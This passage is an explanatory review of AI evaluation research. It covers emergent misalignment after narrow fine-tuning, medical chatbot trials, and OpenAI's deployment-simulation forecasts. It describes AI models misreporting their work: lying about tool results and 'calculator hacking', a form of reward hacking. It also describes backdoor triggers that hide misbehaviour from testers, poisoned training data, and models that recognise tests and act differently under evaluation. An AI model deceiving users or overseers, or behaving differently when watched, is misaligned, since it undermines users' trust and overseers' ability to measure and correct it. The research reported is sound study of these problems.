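Researchers have also looked for the character in the network's internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Training on tasks such as insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which otherwise responds to toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships, and this feature then became active on questions unrelated to code. Features associated with sarcasm and satirical bad advice also mattered. Several groups found that they could raise or lower the amount of misalignment by adding or subtracting such patterns of activity, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that the patterns affect behaviour. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes wrote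 in their chain of thought that they had to adopt a "bad boy persona".

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared separately fine-tuned models and identified the attention heads (the components that fetch information from earlier in the text) most involved in the misalignment. Three of the top five were in the same locations in every model. If that holds more widely, a detector built for one case might work on others. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that different fine-tunes can produce qualitatively different kinds of misalignment, and that it is still unclear why narrow training has such broad effects.

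Wang and colleagues proposed monitoring the model's internal features, which could give a warning before the behaviour is obvious. Evans thinks reading the chain of thought is useful with present models, because bad intentions are often explicit in it, but he is unsure how long that will last. Neither method clearly solves the trigger problem. If the persona feature is active only when the trigger is present, a tester who doesn't have the trigger will see normal internal activity as well as normal answers.

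### Objections and replies

The Nature referee doubted that the result mattered in practice, because few companies would fine-tune a product on insecure code and a realistic dataset would probably contain only a small share of bad examples. Betley and colleagues conceded that emergent misalignment is unlikely where practitioners curate their data carefully. They replied that an attacker could poison a dataset, that developers often train on text written by other models, which may have faults of their own, and that OpenAI's safety classifiers had not flagged their data as malicious. In OpenAI's experiments, insecure code had to make up 75% of the training data before misalignment appeared, but 25% was enough for bad medical advice. Most of these datasets are at least partly synthetic. When Wang and colleagues used wrong answers written by people, the model became broadly misaligned but also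 incoherent, which makes the result harder to interpret.

The referee also objected to the low rates. On 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, in addition to the eight main ones, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. Betley and colleagues responded by reporting much higher rates for GPT-4.1 on the same questions. They also argued that a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time. They are right, but a low rate makes the problem easier to miss. If a model gives misaligned answers 3% of the time, a tester who asks eight questions once each has only a 22% chance of seeing one.

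All these rates depend on how researchers score the outputs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the rates shift substantially when researchers score the same outputs with a different judge or cut-off, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It proposes comparing each model with its own earlier version and with a matched model trained on harmless data. Betley and colleagues had checked by hand that they broadly agreed with their judge, and they consider the effect's existence more important than its exact size. This is a good defence of the discovery, but it does not help a developer set an acceptance threshold of, say, 1%.

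Other critics question what the answers mean. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post, points out that a model trained on risky financial advice may respond to "What is your wish?" with more financial advice, which shows that it has carried over its topic rather than changed its character. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, another post, reports that GPT-4o judged the insecure-code model's answers far more likely than the original model's to come from a human. On this view, the training removed the assistant's polish, so the model produces the range of things that people write, some of them vile. This may be partly right, but it does not readily explain why training on the same code had so little effect when the user had asked for it.

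*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a problem for proposed cures. Its experiments reproduced the misalignment, and a handful of good examples at first seemed to remove it almost immediately. But most of that recovery came from differences in response length. When lengths were evened out, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Wang and colleagues had also reported that a small number of harmless examples greatly reduces misalignment, and that result is worth checking for the same effect of length.

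### How predictable it has become

Once they knew what to look for, other groups found the effect quickly. They wrote datasets in which people ask innocent questions and receive subtly harmful answers, and broad misalignment followed from bad advice on medicine, law, finance, extreme sports and car maintenance. The peer review file includes these rates of misaligned answers from one such group, Chua and colleagues:

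| Narrow training data | Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Harmful legal advice | 5% | 40% |
| Harmful security advice | 14% | 51% |

A reader of the original preprint could have predicted that every cell in this table would be above zero, and probably that the stronger model would do worse. It would have been very hard to predict that legal advice would have a third of the effect of medical advice in one model and nearly the same effect in the other.

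It is also hard to predict whether a given model will be affected. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models, both with over 200 billion parameters. The correlation between size and severity was 0.67, so size accounts for a little under half of the variation. But Turner and colleagues, whose work Betley and colleagues summarise, had found some misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters trained on bad advice. Betley and colleagues followed a Qwen model through training and concluded that stopping early would not be a simple remedy. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, however, stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task.

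Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) come closest to forecasting how narrow training will affect an individual model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they used a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A model's behaviour before the training is a poorer guide. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text about AI in the initial training of four models. Some behaved much better as a result, but all four became misaligned after further training on each of three narrow datasets. A developer who fine-tunes a model that passed its safety tests therefore has to test it again.

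Checking the training data is not enough, because data that looks harmless can still make a model misbehave. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a 2026 study, researchers had a misaligned model write number sequences, then removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. Evans's group also trained a model on 90 individually harmless facts about a person, such as a favourite composer. Together the facts matched Hitler's biography, and the model began to identify as Hitler. Qureshi, who interviewed Evans for 80,000 Hours, remarks that the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

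A developer can now test for emergent misalignment in an afternoon by sampling a few hundred answers to open-ended questions, in the format that people or programs will use. This will catch most cases like the original one but miss those with an unknown trigger. The test needs no theory of personas, and anyone could have run it in 2024. Betley ran it because a model had given itself a strangely low score and he was curious. Developers could routinely question every fine-tuned model on subjects far from its training. That would give them some chance of finding the next behaviour of this kind, though they would have to recognise it in answers that nobody had thought to score.

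## Medical chatbots that did well alone and badly with the public

The insecure-code models gave bad answers because further training had changed them. A chatbot can also fail when nothing is wrong with the model, because the person using it leaves out something important or ignores good advice. Tests of the model alone cannot detect these failures. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where language models do well on licensing exams and many people already ask them about symptoms.

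*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. The models nearly always named a relevant condition when given the whole case, but people using the same models did so only about a third of the time. Results were more favourable in a Nairobi study where one of those models assisted clinicians.

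### The trial with the public

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to decide what mattered, as a real patient would. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed which of five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists.

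Participants said which health service they needed and which conditions they had in mind. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. Bean and colleagues registered the design and analysis of the human trial in advance, but added the tests of the models alone later.

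| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Whichever model they used, participants named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. They chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, which was about as well as the control group did. Overall, 43% of participants' choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing.

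The chatbot users were significantly worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, though the paper's abstract describes them only as "no better". The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If the chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, the control group succeeded about 47% of the time.

Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalised. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right. The question about the course of action avoided this problem because it allowed only one choice, and GPT-4o and Command R+ on their own still did significantly better on it than any group of chatbot users.

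### Where the right answer was lost

On average across the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the model received the full text. Participants then named a relevant condition in their answers at most half as often as one came up in the conversations.

The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people whose scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice to lie down in a dark room. The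 other, who had added that the headache came on suddenly, got advice to seek emergency care. Doctors ask for such details because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

The models made mistakes of their own. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. Two gave the right answer at first and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Another recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

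Participants also had trouble recognising a good suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done no better. A satisfaction survey would therefore not have revealed the problem, much as thumbs-up clicks did not reveal the problem with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

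More medical knowledge in the models would have helped users very little. If the models had been right about the full cases every time instead of 95% of the time, and the users' success rate had risen in proportion, it would have gone from 34.5% to about 36%. A model that asked better questions, or explained which of its suggestions was most likely, might have helped much more, but multiple-choice exams don't measure those skills.

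### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted their results. They first gave the models 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while the people who used it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

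The other test used simulated patients. Developers often have a language model play the patient because it can hold hundreds of conversations at little cost. The researchers gave GPT-4o the scenarios, told it to use simple language and not to invent symptoms, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, much more often than real people did. Their choices also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either in all ten runs or in none.

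A test that exaggerates performance can still be useful if it shows which cases are hard. To check this, the researchers fitted a line relating participants' scores on each scenario to those of the simulated patients. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people also scored ten points higher, on average. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error were as large as ±0.51, so a modest relationship remains possible, though none of the ranges extends above 0.62.

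This is probably because a language model that has been given the case describes it too well. Some evaluations still use simulated patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested a tool for emergency triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the tool, the simulated patient and the LLM judge. People also scored the tool's outputs, but that cannot show what would have happened if a real patient had left out the main symptom.

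### Whether newer models would do better

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all the models it tested are now old. Its participants received £2.25 each to imagine having an illness. A real patient can feel where the pain is and may describe it better, but may also be frightened. The trial used common conditions, and rarer ones might give different results.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but do not know whether the people using them will benefit.

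A newer product has done poorly even without human users. OpenAI launched its consumer health tool, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test with 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of all emergencies. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice often changed, usually towards less urgent care, when the text mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. Real users also pass on such remarks, so a trial with people might give even worse results.

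### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, an assistant that Penda built on GPT-4o and tested with OpenAI. It checks the patient's electronic record as the clinician fills it in, following instructions that include Kenyan guidelines. A green mark means it has found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice the clinician can ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but still makes every decision.

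From January to April 2025, Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The paper's abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know that the study was about an assistant or which clinicians had it. They rated each record from 1 to 5 in four categories, and a rating of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error.

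| Type of error | Without assistant | With assistant | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) |

These figures are for the main period, which began in March. The two columns of error rates are calculated from the paper's relative reductions and its estimates of the number of assisted visits needed to avoid one error. The doctors still found a treatment error in about half of assisted visits. Pairs of doctors agreed only moderately better than chance about whether a record contained an error, but random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one.

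A more serious objection is that the doctors judged notes rather than patients. Clinicians with the assistant wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping. When language models rated the notes, the measured reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had also guided what the clinicians wrote. OpenAI funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis.

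The assistant's effect depended heavily on how Penda introduced it. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower, which could easily be due to chance, and many clinicians were leaving red warnings unresolved. Penda found that the assistant slowed down when many people used it at once, a problem that had not appeared in tests before launch, and fixed this. Penda also had respected colleagues coach the other clinicians, and told clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the control group, where the assistant ran without showing its warnings. Penda had also adjusted the assistant's instructions during the first month, so coaching was not the only possible cause.

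### Whether patients recovered better

About a week later, Korom and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how patients felt. In the assisted group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the unassisted group, but about 60% of patients did not answer. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who had received medicines that the doctors judged inappropriate were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%).

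A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes directly (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the assistant, decided whether each reported problem was a treatment failure. Failures included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses.

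Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the assisted patients and 9% of the others.

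The trial therefore did not show that patients benefited, but it was only large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death would require more than 100,000 patients. Clinicians with the assistant again wrote better notes, and their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as those of clinicians without it. The reviewers attributed no serious adverse events to the assistant.

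The physicians also examined 1,000 of the red warnings. They judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of cases and partly in 57%. The physicians thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified 72% of the time. Clinicians, like the British public, often failed to act on good suggestions. Agweyu and colleagues had added no incentives to use the assistant, so the conditions were closer to those in the first month of the earlier study.

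### Testing the model with its users

GPT-4o was therefore part of one system that did worse than an ordinary web search in a trial and another that reduced errors in written records. Clinicians can examine the patient and know what to write down, and AI Consult read their notes without anyone having to type a question. Students also benefited in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with a language model found the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without.

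These studies differed in their tasks, interfaces and measures of success as well as in their users, so we cannot tell how much of the difference in results came from medical training. Training is not enough to ensure that people do well with AI. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone. Another found that a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only slightly. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot will help its patients therefore has to test it with patients, through the interface they will use, even if it has already done well with nurses.

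### How general the problem is

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that the problem extends well beyond medicine. It collects 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which a system did well on a standard measure but disappointed in use. In some cases, the measure was a poor substitute for what mattered. In one study, about 40% of the programs that the coding assistant Copilot completed had a security weakness, which tests of whether code runs correctly do not detect. In other cases, the measure covered too short a time. Students finish more assignments with AI, for example, but may learn less. Sometimes a good average hid poor results for a particular group.

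This collection shows that such failures occur in many fields, but not how often, because Mondal and Bhardwaj included only failures. About a dozen of the cases do not involve generative AI, including intensive care alarms and a program that predicts reoffending. A few are worries rather than measurements. The paper gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places, though its table lists 28. Few of the cases closely resemble the British trial, where the model could give the right answer on its own but users did not get it. The closest involves students who followed Copilot's suggestions into long, fruitless attempts to fix their code.

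Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring how much a system changes what its users can do. Evaluators would compare people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, which is essentially what Bean and colleagues did. Evaluators would also test people without the AI after they had used it for a while, to see whether they had learned from it or come to depend on it. There was some evidence of learning in the Nairobi study. The share of visits in which the assistant's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, but stayed at 45–50% among the others.

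Mondal and Bhardwaj also want to use simulated users to save time, but only after checking them against data from real ones. They take seriously the objection that tests with real users are too expensive, but the developer of a chatbot aimed at the public could afford a trial like the British one before every major release. Its 1,298 participants cost £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, not counting the doctors' and researchers' time. A trial with 100,000 patients, by contrast, would probably take longer than the model stays on the market.

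## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour from past conversations

A company with a popular chatbot can learn about its users without recruiting any, because it has records of their conversations with earlier models. In a method it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI removes the old model's reply from such a conversation and has a new model write one instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on the company's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their study is probably the best evidence so far that testing before release can predict how often a model will misbehave afterwards, and it openly reports the predictions that failed.

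### From old conversations to a forecast

Let X be the model that the developer wants to release and Y the one already in use. The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each message and everything before it, and delete whatever followed.
2. Have X write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
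4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a grading procedure for each, and count how often each occurs.
5. If X is released, apply the same grading procedure to its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues write the predicted rate for a kind of misbehaviour c as r_c(X → Y). It is the share of regenerated replies in which the grader finds that misbehaviour. The realised rate, r_c(X), is the share of X's real replies in which the same grader finds it after release. If the grader finds harassment in 40 of 200,000 regenerated replies and later in 210 of 700,000 real ones, the predicted rate is 20 per 100,000 and the realised rate is 30 per 100,000, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.5.

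Because the messages come from ordinary use, nobody has to guess what users will ask. The 3/n bound also requires representative trials, and these messages come much closer to that than invented prompts do.

### The trial on four releases

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 graded only the last reply in each conversation.

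The researchers compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, which uses real prompts that earlier models had handled badly and covers nine of the 20 categories. OpenAI warns in GPT-5.4's system card that error rates on this test do not represent average traffic, so the researchers used results for earlier models to convert them into expected real rates. They had only three earlier models to base the conversion on in each category. The other alternative was to assume that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

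For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts, which came too late to inform a decision about release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

The researchers found two errors in the figures for the alternatives, and correcting them made their own method look worse. Its advantage over Challenging Prompts had a p-value of 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. They do not treat the 0.047 as confirmation, because they found and corrected the errors after seeing the outcomes.

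### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 13 times. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

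The gap between 92% and 54% somewhat overstates the difference between the two methods. Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts were about extremist content, where the test found no unsafe answers from any model and so predicted no change. Without that category, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times. In the 14 cases where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Before a release, a developer does not know which rates will change a lot, so it cannot tell which predictions of direction are most reliable.

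The forecasts of actual rates were also fairly close, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs of predicted and realised rates. A logarithmic scale makes sense because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others. But that spread also makes a high correlation easy to achieve, since common problems tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change.

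The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

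The forecast for lying about tools is the method's best result. The real rate more than tripled, and the simulation came within 5% of it. A developer with that forecast could have looked for the cause before release. But the forecast for fabricated facts was less than half the real rate, although that rate had changed little since GPT-5.2.

For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the real outcome was under that forecast. If a forecast gives a rate p and the grader then finds K cases in N replies, the score is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N, and lower is better. The simulation scored better than reusing the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, a difference that was not statistically significant (p-value 0.66). The gain on lying about tools and the loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled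 out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

Reusing the old rates takes no extra work and is hard to improve on when little changes, but it can never predict an increase. The simulation's forecasts were closer than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in only three of the other nine.

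### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its web search tool to do a sum while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues class this as a form of reward hacking. The sum may be right, but the user gets a false account of where the answer came from.

Nobody had thought of this behaviour before GPT-5.1's release, so no test for it existed. The researchers' audit later found it in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. The audit did not need a question about browsers and sums, because it searches ordinary replies for anything that looks like misbehaviour. The behaviour was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these models. Finding it was a success, but one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how many others the audit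 would catch.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast also implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

The researchers looked for the source of the error by having GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. In the categories with the largest errors, the rate of misbehaviour was not close to the rate in real use, which suggests that the simulated conditions did not match the product. Switching between GPT-5.4's conversations and GPT-5.2's made much less difference. With perfectly realistic conditions, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

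Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was in their software for generating replies, which differed from the software that serves real users. Calculator hacking is a way of using a tool, so a difference in the set-up would plausibly affect it more than it would affect, say, hateful language. They have since corrected this, but the paper does not include a later blind forecast of ChatGPT traffic that would show how much the correction helps.

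The same fault could also hide a new behaviour from the audit. The audit needs a few clear examples to find a behaviour, even if their frequency is wrong, but at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain only three or four. The researchers assumed that the audit would reliably notice any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. On that assumption, their audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations should have revealed any new kind of misalignment with a rate above about 0.003%, and it found none.

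### Whether a model knows it is in a test

Realistic conversations also make a test harder for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness, its recognition that someone is testing it, in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model each finished conversation and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", reasoning about how people will check or grade its work.

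| Measure | Ordinary tests | Simulated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | At most 14% | 5.4% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | At most 0.05% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.8–76% | At most 0.3% | 0.12% |

The limits for simulated conversations follow from the paper's statement that each rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. The second row covers only ordinary tests of alignment, because the model never made such statements in tests of ability.

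The model easily recognised ordinary tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often doing homework or trying out the model's abilities. Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, and neither proves that the model behaves differently when tested. However, monitors judged that thoughts about being tested influenced the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulated conversations.

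Earlier work had raised this problem. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, trained two models to reason about rules against scheming before acting. In tests, covert misbehaviour by one of the models, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI and Apollo warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests might be confounding such results. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

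*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six OpenAI models responded worse to safety warnings in a test than in similar real coding work, contrary to the usual fear that models behave better when they know someone is watching. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models stated in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones. Yet their success rates were 10 to 37 percentage points lower in the test.

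A likely reason is that some models misunderstood the purpose of the test. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. In an experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling the model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones.

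A developer therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that the real failure rate is somewhat higher than the measured one. These real-use rates are hundreds of times the 0.018% in Williams and colleagues' study. The models, product and type of task all differed, so figures for evaluation awareness do not carry over easily between settings.

### Agents that act on other systems

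Deployment simulation is easiest for chat, because the model mostly needs the earlier messages to reply. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. Those files and services may have changed by the time of the test. The developer also cannot run an unreleased model on live systems, since it might do the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

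Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool responses, and, in read-only form, some network services. To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A result of 50% would mean GPT-5.4 did no better than guessing.

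That is a large improvement, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and the researchers had refined the instructions for the two roles against each other over eight rounds. A more capable model may notice things that GPT-5.4 missed. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously fake to the next.

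### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection that outside evaluators could use. Its creators gathered it in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

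Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private data, but still useful. They differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time. This is clearly better than guessing, but any single comparison would still have about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

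Outside evaluators usually cannot see a model's full chain of thought, which the graders used to identify deception. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Outsiders also need the developer's permission to use a model before its release. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies'.

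### What past conversations leave out

The ChatGPT forecasts apply only to the traffic the researchers sampled. The sample excluded conversations with file attachments, temporary chats, business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding product) and the API, which other companies use to build products on the models. It also excluded anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, and someone worried about a blood test may upload the results. Models could misbehave more or less often in the excluded conversations than in the sampled ones.

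The simulation also regenerates only one reply. The earlier conversation was with the old model, so the simulation cannot show a new model gradually leading users astray. This would matter for a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which is not one of the 20 categories. Emotional reliance is one of them and also develops over many messages, and its real rate was three times the forecast. But Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to unrealistic conditions, and simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments.

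Using the same automated grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts, the predicted and realised rates will both be half the true rates, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict its grader's verdicts, not whether those verdicts are correct. The grader also relies partly on the model's chain of thought to detect deception, and future models may reason less openly.

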